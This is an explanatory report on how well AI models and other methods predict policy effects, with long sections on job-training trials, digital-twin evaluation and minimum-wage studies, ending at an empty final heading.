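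The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so asking it again would not have helped. It was least accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments dated from 2000 to 2024, so its training data may have included reports of many of them, although Chen and colleagues looked separately at the newest ones for this reason. The test covered only the direction of an effect, which cannot help anyone choose between two policies that both raise employment.

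Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked AI models to forecast the sizes of effects and tested them only on results that came out after their knowledge cutoffs. She used *pre-registrations*, which are public descriptions of a study's design and the outcomes it will measure, filed before the researchers know the results. She also used the longer analysis plans that sometimes come with them. Most of the pre-registrations came from the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials. Thirty-nine papers had results that first appeared in 2026 and a registration detailed enough to use.

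Claude Opus 5 turned the registrations into forecasting questions, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. Neither was given the finished papers. Each question specifies the treatment, the comparison group, the outcome and the unit. For example, one asks by how many percentage points a set of offers will raise the probability that a visitor buys something from a shop. In a separate step, models extracted the results from the papers and matched them to the questions. The reviewers who judged the matches could not see the forecasts. Most questions were dropped during this process.

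| Stage | Questions | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the registrations | 14,103 | 39 |
| Matched to a reported result | 5,307 | 39 |
| Converted to SD units | 3,171 | 39 |
| Left after removing results that are not treatment effects | 3,068 | 39 |
| Left after removing poor matches and a few unsuitable questions | 1,459 | 36 |

Six models then answered the questions without internet access. Each gave an average forecast and a range, usually in the trial's own units, and Vivalt converted these to standard deviations (SDs). For example, if 20% of people in the control group have a job, the SD is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so a rise of 4 percentage points is an effect of 0.10 SD.

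GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six, has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Vivalt therefore scored it only on the 21 papers whose results appeared from May onwards, which supplied 862 questions. The *mean squared error* (MSE) in the table is the average squared gap between forecast and result, so large misses count heavily. Each paper has equal weight, regardless of its number of questions.

| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Mean error (SD) | MSE |
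|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect, every time | not given | not given | 0.040 |
| Pooled results of earlier studies of the same policy (older data) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than the two simple rules, but those are easy to beat because they use no information about the study in question. The last row is a more demanding comparison. It uses *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of earlier studies and which governments often rely on. Vivalt based it on her 2020 collection of 635 evaluations in developing countries. For 47 combinations of a policy and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, she left out one study at a time and predicted its result from the others.

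That comparison favors the AI, because the older studies had larger effects and so left room for larger errors. When Vivalt rescaled the older effects to match the size of the new ones, the MSE of the meta-analyses fell from 0.095 to 0.035. That is still worse than GPT-6 Astra's 0.021, but the p-value is 0.116, so chance could explain the gap. An analyst could also improve on a plain meta-analysis by adjusting for differences between the studies. Vivalt calculates that these adjustments would have to remove at least 40% of the unexplained variation in effects to match GPT-6 Astra. In her 2020 data, adjusting for the single most useful characteristic typically removed about 10%.

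The table has no row for human experts because Vivalt did not collect human forecasts of these results, so the test does not show whether AI systems now predict trials better than economists do. Newer models were only a little better than slightly older ones. On the same 21 papers, the four models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had MSEs of about 0.023. GPT-5.1 did worse, at 0.030.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

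A model may have seen the results of a paper released after its training cutoff, because economists often present findings long before they release a paper. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in seminar abstracts, slides, CVs and news reports, and excluded any paper that had one. She also told the models to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none from the 39 papers she kept but some from papers she had excluded, which suggests that this check can work.

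Two other findings make leaks an unlikely explanation. First, after Vivalt removed the papers each model had forecast best, one by one, up to about half of the sample, the model still beat the average-effect rule on the remaining papers. A model that had memorised some papers should have done suspiciously well on those and poorly on the rest. Second, GPT-5.1 beat both simple rules even though its knowledge ends in September 2024, more than a year before the first of these results came out.

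The registrations themselves gave the models some help, because researchers sometimes revise a plan late in a study and a few plans contained pilot findings. The plan for an experiment on racial discrimination by American nursing homes reported pilot gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. A model that has read those numbers is partly extrapolating from a small version of the same trial. When the papers with pilot findings are excluded, GPT-6 Astra's MSE rises only slightly, to 0.023, against 0.038 for the average-effect rule. This comparison is closer to the position of an official with a new idea, who would have no such pilot.

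### Do the models know when they are unsure?

Each model also gave a range that should contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results fell inside the range, close enough to 80% for chance to explain the difference. For GPT-5.1, only 65.3% did, so it was overconfident.

The width of the ranges was also useful, because a model's forecasts tended to miss by more when it gave wider ranges. Among the people on the prediction platform, by contrast, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. The models' ranges are for the result a trial will report, which includes chance variation, and not for the policy's true effect.

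### How much of this concerns public policy?

Judging by their subjects, only two of the 36 papers clearly evaluate a rule that applies to the public. One is about phone bans in schools, and the other is about limits on buying sugary drinks with SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. About a dozen more, on a generous count, test services a government might pay for, such as support for job seekers or extra help in schools. The others cover subjects like using AI to draft patents, the motivation of online workers and public attitudes to antitrust law. None of the 36 tests a minimum wage, a tax rate or anything else that works through a whole economy.

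The sample behind GPT-6 Astra's score is even thinner. The phone-ban paper appeared too early to be included, which leaves the sugary-drinks paper. Of the sample's 862 questions, 594 come from just two papers, the nursing-home study and one about reading newspapers during Brazil's 2022 election. Counting each paper equally keeps those two from dominating the average, but it also gives each of four single-question papers as much weight as the Brazilian paper, which has 319 questions.

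Selection may also have made the task easier. Vivalt could score only about one question in ten, because the papers did not report the other results in a form she could match or convert. She also preferred detailed registrations, and models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions. Ministers often first ask what a policy would do when the proposal is only a paragraph long. This test gives little direct evidence that models can forecast the effects of such policies well, though they may well be able to.

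### Choosing between two policies

An error of 0.12 SD may sound small, but what matters for a choice is how it compares with the gap between the options. Part of GPT-6 Astra's measured error is not its fault, because a trial's reported effect differs from the true effect by chance. For papers that give a standard error (SE), the usual measure of that chance variation, Vivalt subtracts it:

adjusted MSE = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − SE²].

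This lowers GPT-6 Astra's MSE on those papers from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so its forecasts typically miss the true effect by about 0.12 SD (the square root of 0.0145). That is slightly more than the median effect Kraft found in trials of education programmes, 0.10 SD.

Now suppose an official asks for forecasts of two policies, and the first comes out ahead by *d*. If the two errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.12, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.12 = 0.17. If the errors are also normally distributed, the probability that the first policy really is better is

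Φ(*d* / 0.17),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its mean.

| Forecast lead | Chance that the leader is truly better | The same, if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 62% | 66% |
| 0.14 SD | 79% | 88% |
| 0.20 SD | 88% | 95% |

Picking the policy with a forecast lead of 0.05 SD is thus only moderately better than tossing a coin. The middle row shows the gap in Kraft's figures between intensive tutoring (0.23 SD) and free school breakfasts (0.09 SD), which is large by the standards of education policy. If those figures had been forecasts rather than results, there would have been about a one-in-five chance that tutoring was the worse choice.

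The last column matters because forecast errors are often related. A model that overestimates the effect of one scheme for job seekers will probably overestimate the effect of a similar one, so part of the shared error cancels when the two are compared. Comparisons between similar policies should therefore be more reliable than the middle column suggests, though this may not hold for very different policies.

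The errors also departed from a normal distribution, with most forecasts close and a few badly wrong. A normal distribution with GPT-6 Astra's MSE would put half of all errors below about 0.10 SD, but half were below 0.053 SD. Leads of the size shown in the table are therefore probably somewhat safer than it indicates, and very large leads are less safe.

Evans and colleagues tested people's forecasts more directly. They collected 104 papers in which people had predicted research results, and picked out pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome. They then combined the forecasts in six ways, such as taking the mean, the median or the most pessimistic forecast, and checked how often each method favoured the policy that turned out better. Some of the methods beat random guessing, but that is a long way from being able to say which policy is best.

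### Why the top pick tends to disappoint

Officials usually have more than two options, and a longer list creates another problem, because the highest forecast is also the one most likely to contain a large error in its policy's favour. Suppose ten policies all have a true effect of 0.10 SD, and an honest, unbiased forecaster makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.12. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 0.28 SD on average, although the policy behind it is no better than the others. With fifty policies, the highest will be about 0.37 SD.

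In practice policies do differ, so the top pick usually is better than average, but by less than the forecast suggests. The remedy is to *shrink* each forecast towards the average for policies of its kind. If true effects have a standard deviation of *s* and forecast errors have a standard deviation of *e*, the right share of the distance from the average to keep is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

With *s* = 0.15 and *e* = 0.12, that is 61%. If the average effect is 0.10 SD, a forecast of 0.40 becomes 0.10 + 0.61 × 0.30 = 0.28. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking people's forecasts like this and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record.

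A good forecaster's predictions may already be partly shrunk toward the average. In Vivalt's data, when GPT-6 Astra's forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the reported effect was 0.086 SD higher on average. So if it forecasts that one policy will outperform another by 0.20 SD, the difference should be about 0.17 SD, and the policies it ranks highest should fall only slightly short of its forecasts.

Shrinking can also change which policy ranks first. Suppose a novel scheme has a forecast of 0.40 SD with a typical error of 0.25, and a familiar one has a forecast of 0.30 SD with a typical error of 0.08. Using the same formula, average (0.10) and *s* (0.15) as before, the novel scheme's forecast falls to 0.18 and the familiar one's only to 0.26. An adviser who ranked them by the raw forecasts would wrongly recommend the novel scheme.

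## Job training: what trials found and whether successes could be repeated

Governments have tested job training more thoroughly than most social policies. American researchers have randomly assigned applicants to training since the 1970s, so anyone recommending a training scheme can use half a century of measured effects as well as forecasts.

### The Job Corps trial

Job Corps is a federal programme for disadvantaged Americans aged 16 to 24. Most participants live at a training centre, where they study for school qualifications and learn a trade. The average stay is about eight months. In the mid-1990s researchers ran a lottery among nearly all of the country's eligible applicants, about 81,000 people. They barred roughly 6,000 from the programme for three years and compared them with a sample of about 9,400 who were free to enrol. Because the lottery covered almost the whole country, the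 result applied to Job Corps as it actually ran, not just to a few showcase centres.

In the fourth year after the lottery, surveys showed participants earning about 12% more than they would have without the programme. The lottery made this comparison sound, but a 2001 cost-benefit analysis also assumed that the gain would last. It put the net benefit to society at nearly $17,000 per participant, most of it from years that nobody had yet observed. Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell (2008), using tax records that covered more years, reported in *Does Job Corps Work?* that the earnings gains had faded, except among people who joined at 20 or older. For participants as a whole, the programme now seemed to cost more than it returned.

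*Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Job Corps Program* (Schochet 2021) found that, about twenty years after the lottery, the older group was still about 4 percentage points more likely to work.

Short summaries tend to lose this kind of detail. An earlier national trial tested training under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal scheme of the 1980s, on more than 20,000 applicants. The published results at 30 months showed earnings gains of about 10% for adult women and 5% for adult men, and none for young people. By the fifth year the gains were no longer statistically significant. Jacobs, in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, writes only that the trial found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, discusses it under the heading "History of Failure". An adviser, human or AI, who had read only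 these summaries would wrongly report that the scheme never helped anyone.

### What the average programme does

Roodman and Massenkoff (2026) pooled 56 randomised American studies in *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, which the AI company Anthropic published in August. According to Anthropic's summary, offering a training place costs about $13,000 and raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Work Shift, a newsletter about education and jobs, gives lower figures from the full review, of about 2 points and $800 a year. Timing may explain part of the gap. *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), a summary by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that conventional training programmes raised employment by 2.8 points in the second year but 1.7 points in years three to five.

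Anthropic has a stake in the subject because it sells technology that may put people out of work. It might have preferred a finding that retraining solves the problem, yet the review concludes that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic's model Claude Opus also extracted the results from the individual studies, which adds another possible source of error. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a separate analysis of 40 programmes for unemployed workers, offers some reassurance about the review's average, at least. It found that training raised the chance of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points.

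According to Anthropic's summary, programmes roughly break even, but few trials follow people for long enough to settle whether a gain of $1,000 a year is worth $13,000. The table uses a constant gain of $1,000 a year and a conventional discount rate of 3%.

| Gain lasts | Value today | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $4,600 | −$8,400 |
| 10 years | $8,500 | −$4,500 |
| 17 years | $13,200 | +$200 |
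| 30 years | $19,600 | +$6,600 |

If the yearly gain is $800 instead, the programme needs about 23 years to pay for itself.

In practice a gain is more likely to shrink gradually than to stop on a given date. If it starts at *g* and falls by a share *d* each year, and the discount rate is *r*, its total value is approximately

*g* / (*r* + *d*).

With *g* = $1,000 and *r* = 3%, the programme breaks even if the gain shrinks by a little under 5% a year. The employment effect fell much faster, from 2.8 to 1.7 points, or roughly 22% a year. At that rate, a $1,000 gain would be worth only $4,000. The comparison is rough, because the two employment figures may not come from the same set of trials, and earnings gains can last while employment effects fade. Still, an adviser who says that training pays for itself is predicting what happens in the second decade after training, for which there is little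 evidence.

Whether the programme is worthwhile also depends on how gains to trainees are weighed against costs to taxpayers. The government recovers more than half of its spending through extra taxes and lower benefit payments, leaving a net cost of up to $6,500 per place. The break-even calculation values a dollar equally whether it goes to a trainee or a taxpayer. Someone who gives more weight to low-income trainees could support the programme even if the gains fade somewhat faster.

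### Sector programmes

A few programmes do far better. *Sector programmes* train people for jobs in one industry that pays well and has vacancies, and work with the employers who will hire them. Per Scholas gives low-income workers 15 weeks of training in information technology, coaches them for interviews and helps them find jobs. Local employers help to design the course, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that has funded long-term follow-ups of the programme. Year Up United gives disadvantaged young adults five months of full-time classes and then places them in six-month internships.

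Conversable Economist's *Sectoral Training* (2022) quotes a review of four trials in which sectoral training programmes raised earnings by 14% to 39%. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used tax records to compare earnings two to five years after enrolment. People assigned to Year Up in a 2013–2014 trial earned $9,627 a year more than the control group. In Per Scholas's 2005 trial in New York, the difference was $8,747, with a standard error of $2,477. Arnold Ventures (2025) puts the cost of Per Scholas at about $8,000 per participant, so a gain of that size would cover the cost in about a year and would not need to last for decades.

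The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews evidence for the US education department, was less positive about Year Up and Project QUEST, a sector programme in Texas. According to Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work*, it credited each with only one or two positive effects and found no benefit on most other measures. The essay argues that the Clearinghouse's rules can be arbitrary and that its reviewers left out newer reports of longer-term gains. The tax records support the essay, at least on Year Up's earnings effects.

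### Why copies fail

Governments have tried to expand successful training programmes. In the 1980s the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, California, produced large earnings gains for young people who had left school, and the US Department of Labor paid other organisations to copy it. Miller, Bos and colleagues (2005) found in *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World* that even the sites that followed the model most closely had no overall effect on young people's employment or earnings over four and a half years.

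Luck is one possible explanation. San Jose had the best result of 13 sites in its trial, and the best of many results usually overstates the true effect, just as the highest of many forecasts is usually too high. But San Jose had also come out well ahead in a separate trial with single mothers, and luck is unlikely to explain both results. It is also an unlikely explanation for Per Scholas, which succeeded in the 2005 trial and again in a trial of WorkAdvance, a sector model that four organisations ran at the same time.

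Another possible explanation is the choice of applicants. J-PAL's *How randomized evaluations build evidence to inform workforce program design* lists screening for basic skills and motivation among the common features of effective sector programmes, and The Stochastic Parrot reports that Per Scholas and three other programmes accept about one applicant in five. Screening doesn't bias these trials, because the lottery takes place among people who have already passed, but it limits what a government that wants to train everyone can learn from them. Suppose the accepted fifth gain $9,000 a year each, and the rest would gain only the $1,000 that ordinary training delivers. Admitting every applicant would cut the average gain to $2,600. Nobody knows how much the rejected applicants would really gain, because the trials left them out.

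Screening can't be the whole explanation, though, because all four WorkAdvance organisations screened their applicants and their results still differed widely. Earnings gains were largest where staff had the most experience of running sector programmes. Arnold Ventures' *Workforce Training Programs That Deliver* notes that Per Scholas still stood out from the other three after seven years. With only four organisations, the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effects of their other differences, including city and industry. But the pattern fits Work Shift's account of the Anthropic review, which says that programmes can need years to build relationships with employers and learn to track which skills those employers want.

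Year Up's curriculum is largely the same everywhere, but its results have varied. Chetty and colleagues estimate that its effect on earnings two years after enrolment rose from $5,198 for people who joined in 2007 to $12,000 for those who joined in 2017. They suggest that the staff got better with practice. A stronger job market could also explain the increase, because the first group's earnings date from 2009, in the aftermath of a financial crisis, and the second group's from 2019, when jobs were plentiful. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that the positive returns to federal training programmes came mostly from the years with the tightest labour markets. The national economy cannot fully explain Year Up's results, however, because the estimated effect rose from $3,781 to $13,247 between the 2007 and 2022 intakes in one city and did not change in another.

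The best predictor of a site's effect was the share of trainees who had a full-time job in the target industry within four months of finishing. The average gain was $3,040 a year at sites where that share was below 31% and $10,163 at sites where it was 80% or more. This pattern may show the value of working closely with employers, but a high placement rate may also reflect a booming local industry or unusually able trainees. Most of these estimates also come from sites without a control group. Chetty and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, errors in the estimates could account for 88% of the relationship.

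There is decent evidence that luck is not the main explanation and some evidence that experience and employers matter, but no trial has varied these ingredients one at a time, so a government can't be sure which parts of a successful programme it has to copy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) recommends fidelity to the original models, but also says that serving thousands more workers will require changes such as shorter courses. Shortened courses may work just as well, but the trials did not test them.

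### From a small trial to a national policy

The trials of sector programmes are an unusual sample. *What Works at Scale* examined recent trials of workforce programmes and found that most were small, did not draw participants at random from the people the policy was meant for, and took place in the biggest cities.

A study outside job training shows how far published effects can exceed what governments get. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined *nudges*, which are small changes in how people receive information or a choice, such as a clearer reminder letter. It compared nudge trials in academic journals with every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The nudges in the journals raised the share of people who did what was intended by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the 126 nudge-unit trials, which covered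 23 million people, the average increase was 1.4 points.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. Small trials can detect only large effects, so if journals prefer significant results, the small trials they publish will mostly be ones where chance exaggerated the effect. Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. The nudge units' 1.4 points is a much better guide for an official because it includes the trials that failed.

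Selective publication probably affects research on job training less, because governments commission large trials and publish the results even when they are disappointing, as with Job Corps. But officials add a similar bias when they copy only the programmes with the most impressive results.

A programme's size can also change its effect. When vacancies are limited, a trainee who gets a job may take it from someone else. A trial then overstates the benefit to society, because the person who lost out may be in the control group or outside the study. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested for this in France by randomly varying the share of young jobseekers in each area who were offered help finding work. The gains for those who got help were temporary and came partly at the expense of those who did not. Sector programmes should reduce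 this problem because they target industries with unfilled vacancies, but a national programme could fill those vacancies quickly.

### Digital twins

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 training programmes in the United States have had a randomised trial. Chetty and colleagues offer a way to evaluate the others by using tax records to predict what trainees would have earned without the programme. They call these predictions *digital twins*.

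For each programme, the researchers train a machine-learning model on people from the same counties who are similar in age to the trainees but never took part. The model predicts later earnings from five years of work history, industry, family situation and neighbourhood, and the researchers then use it to predict every trainee's earnings. The estimated effect is the trainees' average actual earnings minus their average predicted earnings, corrected for the model's errors on non-participants who closely resemble the trainees.

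Comparing trainees with other people can mislead, because the two groups may differ in ways that tax records don't show, such as motivation. Economists have worried about this since 1986, when Robert LaLonde showed that such comparisons often failed to reproduce the results of a randomised trial. Chetty and colleagues therefore checked their predictions against 37 trials, covering 24 programmes. Their model did not use the control groups' earnings. For Year Up, it predicted an effect of $10,116 a year, compared with $9,627 in the trial. Across all 37 trials, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93.

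The typical gap between a twins estimate and a trial result (the root mean square) was $2,333 a year. Some of that gap is chance variation in the control group's average ($1,366) and in the prediction ($795). Removing both leaves the error that comes from unmeasured differences between trainees and other people:

√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717.

The twins method's total error is $2,073 for a group of the usual size, once chance variation in the trainees' own earnings is added back. The trials' typical error, which comes from chance alone, is $2,126. If the twins method has to use the same number of trainees as the trials, its error rises to $2,257, so the two are about equally accurate. LaLonde's older method, applied to the same 37 trials, was off by $4,485 even before adding chance variation in the trainees' earnings.

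Most of the improvement depends on combining long work histories, large samples and a flexible model. A version that used people's age, sex and family situation but not their work history was off by $10,603. The method is therefore untested for school leavers, recent immigrants and others with little or no earnings record. It also relies on the hidden differences between trainees and non-trainees being about as large in a new programme as in the 37 trials, which is less likely if the programme selects its trainees in an unusual way.

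A twins estimate has a margin of error of about $4,100 either way. That is precise enough to distinguish Year Up at its best from a programme that does nothing. It can also be more useful than an old trial from another city, because Year Up's true effect varied widely across its nine trial sites (a standard deviation of $7,000). But the margin is about four times the $1,000 that the average programme adds, so for an ordinary programme the method usually cannot distinguish a worthwhile gain from none. A single trial of typical size can't either, which is why Roodman and Massenkoff had to pool 56 studies to find the average.

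Chetty also has a financial interest in the method's reputation, since he leads Opportunity Capital, which uses it to invest in training programmes. The comparison with published trials is a safeguard, but few outsiders can repeat it because the tax records are confidential.

Digital twins also cannot evaluate a programme that has not started. The method predicts what trainees would have earned without the training and subtracts that from what they did earn afterwards, so it needs trainees who have finished and spent a year or two at work. A minister considering a new programme could use the tax records to predict what eligible people will earn without it, but would still need an expert, or an AI model of the kind that Vivalt tested, to forecast what they will earn with it.

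## The minimum wage: disagreement that survives the evidence

Researchers can't test a minimum wage the way they test job training, because no government assigns minimum wages at random. They wait until a state raises its minimum, then choose other places to estimate what would have happened without the increase. Competent economists choose different places, and some still disagree about increases that took effect years ago.

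Theory doesn't settle the matter either. In a competitive labour market, employers who have to pay more will hire fewer people. But an employer with few local rivals may hold pay down and leave some jobs unfilled, because attracting one more worker would mean raising everyone's pay. A minimum wage removes that reason, since the employer must pay everyone the higher wage anyway. Where employers have this kind of power, which economists call *monopsony*, a moderate minimum wage can increase employment, though a high enough one will still reduce it.

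### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its minimum at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, compared 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania. They telephoned the restaurants about a month before the increase and again about eight months after it. When 39 restaurants did not respond the second time, an interviewer drove to each one and found that six had closed for good. Card and Krueger counted those six as having no workers, so that closures would show up as lost jobs.

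The table gives the average number of workers per restaurant, with each part-timer counted as half a worker.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

The method, called *difference in differences*, assumes that without the increase, employment at New Jersey's restaurants would have changed by as much as it did at Pennsylvania's. It would then have fallen from 20.4 workers per restaurant to 18.3. Employment was instead 21.0, so the estimated effect is a gain of 2.7 workers per restaurant (2.76 before rounding), or 13%.

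Most of that gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether New Jersey's restaurants would also have shrunk without the new law. Card and Krueger checked this by looking at New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more, which the law barely affected. These restaurants lost about 2.2 workers on average, almost the same as the restaurants in Pennsylvania.

The 13% estimate is still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 5.4 extra workers, and some of Card and Krueger's other calculations gave gains that chance could explain. Their study is better evidence against a large job loss than for a gain.

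Neumark and Wascher (1995), in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, challenged the result with payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains. For comparable restaurants, the telephone data showed employment rising by 17.6% in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania, while the payroll records showed it falling by 4.6%. Changes in employment also varied three times as much in the telephone data, which suggests that managers had often answered inaccurately. But random mistakes make an estimate less precise without biasing it, so they are not a good explanation for why the telephone data showed a rise and the payroll records a fall.

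Card and Krueger replied in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (1998) with official payroll data, which showed similar or slightly faster growth in New Jersey. They traced the conflicting result to a few restaurants with one franchise owner, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania records for an earlier study by the Employment Policies Institute, a group with ties to the restaurant industry. Trends in the sample behind that result also differed between restaurants that reported weekly, every two weeks and monthly. After adjusting for this, they found that hours worked grew equally fast in both states. The effect in New Jersey was probably too small to detect in any of these data.

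### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Economists often state the effect of a minimum wage on employment as an *own-wage elasticity*, the percentage change in employment for each 1% that the policy adds to pay. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) reports a median elasticity of −0.15 across 28 American studies of restaurants, which means that employment falls by 1.5% when a minimum wage raises pay by 10%. UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026) describes a broader review by David Neumark and Peter Shirley, in which most American studies from the early 1990s to 2021 found that a higher minimum wage lowers employment, especially among younger and less educated workers. The two findings are compatible, because most studies can find a loss while the typical loss is small.

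The sharpest current dispute is about a 2019 study by Cengiz, Dube and two colleagues, which examined 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016. It found that jobs paying less than the new minimum disappeared, but almost as many appeared just above it, so total employment barely changed. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (2026), Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez used the same data sources, period and basic method but changed several other choices, and they found significant job losses. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) puts the average loss at around 1% of employment, with somewhat larger losses in restaurants.

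One of the disputed choices is whether to divide employment by population. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 adults and 600,000 jobs, and after a minimum wage increase it has 990,000 adults and 594,000 jobs. The share of adults with jobs is still 60%, although there are 6,000 fewer jobs. Cengiz and colleagues, who divided by each period's population, would report no effect, while Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, who held population fixed, would report a 1% loss. The loss belongs in the estimate if people left because the increase had put them out of work, but not if they left because of high rents, and employment figures alone can't show why they left.

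The 2019 study also counted only jobs paying between $4 below the new minimum and $5 above it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez counted all jobs, because a restaurant that closes lays off its better-paid staff too. That is a fair point, but a wider count also includes well-paid jobs gained or lost for reasons unrelated to the minimum wage.

The results also depend on how much weight each state gets. California and New York seem to have lost fewer jobs than other states, so the estimated loss is larger when states are weighted equally than when they are weighted by population. Either choice is reasonable, since weighting by population better shows what happened to the typical worker and equal weighting better shows what happened in the typical state.

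Critics also suggest that some of the job losses Neumark and his co-authors found reflect older trends, not the policy. In *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024) rejected an earlier finding of job losses by Neumark's team on the grounds that employment in the areas the team compared was already following different trends in the 1990s. City Journal reports that the economist Jonathan Roth has raised a similar worry about the 2026 paper.

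### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour for workers at fast-food chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. Such a large, sudden increase should have made any job losses easier to see.

*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) and Dube's study of the same law use the same two government datasets. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) counts workers on employers' payrolls, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) also track people joining and leaving jobs. Both studies find that the law raised average fast-food pay by 7% or 8%. That is much less than the 25% rise in the minimum wage, partly because some restaurants were exempt and several cities already had minimum wages above $16.

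| Estimate | Comparison | Change in fast-food jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Clemens and colleagues, first version, QCEW | rest of the country, September 2023 to September 2024 | −2.7% |
| The same, adjusted for earlier trend | as above, allowing for California's faster growth before the law | −3.2% |
| The same, adjusted for other industries | as above, allowing for California industries with few minimum-wage workers | −3.6% |
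| Clemens and colleagues, revised version | two years, both datasets | about −3.5% |
| Dube, simple comparison, QCEW | 20 states with a $7.25 minimum | −1.4% |
| Dube, reweighted comparison, QCEW | the same states, weighted to match California's past | −0.3% |
| Dube, QWI | 16 versions, data to the end of 2024 | −0.6% to +1.7% |

The first three rows come from a brief that Clemens's team wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The team's middle estimate, a loss of 3.2%, amounts to about 18,000 jobs, while a loss of 0.3% would be about 1,700.

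The estimates differ mainly because the teams use different methods to work out what California's fast-food employment would have been without the law. Clemens and colleagues assumed that it would have kept growing slightly faster than elsewhere, as it had before the law, and so got a larger loss. Dube compared California with a weighted mix of states whose combined employment had followed a similar path since 2015. Idaho makes up 61% of the mix and Utah 22%. Fast-food employment in this mix grew less after the law than in the 20 states as a whole, so California's shortfall almost vanished. Dube's simple and reweighted estimates differ by 1.1 percentage points, even though they use the same data. The close match in the past makes the comparison more plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that California would have kept following Idaho and Utah.

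Even the two simple comparisons differ, at −2.7% and −1.4%. The starting point probably matters more than the choice of comparison states. Clemens's team measured from September 2023, when California passed the law, whereas Dube's earlier period goes back to 2015. Dube's use of states that kept the federal minimum is unlikely to explain the gap, because Clemens's team found a slightly larger loss when it excluded states that had raised their minimums.

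Dube also argues that the QCEW exaggerates the loss. It counts everyone paid during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so if one cook replaces another within that period, one job counts as two workers. Higher pay made people less likely to quit, which would lower the count even if restaurants had as many jobs filled. This could explain why the QCEW at first showed a larger fall than the QWI, but not the revised estimates from Clemens's team, in which both datasets show about the same fall after two years.

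Private data haven't resolved the disagreement. A study led by Michael Reich at the University of California, Berkeley, used sources including job-site data, payroll data and mobile phone locations, and found that weekly pay rose by 11% with no loss of employment (reported in Fortune, 2026). Pandit, an economist at Northeastern University, also used phone locations, but found about 8% fewer staff on site. Pandit attributes this mainly to shorter hours and fewer people per shift, which a count of employees would miss.

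### The same data in many hands

Researchers also reach different conclusions on other subjects, even when they use the same data. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced more than 1,200 estimates. About a quarter showed a significant reduction in support, 17% showed a significant increase, and the rest were compatible with no effect.

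The organisers recorded every choice they could identify in the teams' work, but these choices explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. Borjas and Breznau later found that teams whose members favoured immigration tended to report results more favourable to it. The teams' question was less precise than how many jobs California's law eliminated, so their results probably varied more than estimates for California would. Still, an official who commissions a single analysis, from an economist or an AI system, sees only one of the answers competent analysts could have reached.

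### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

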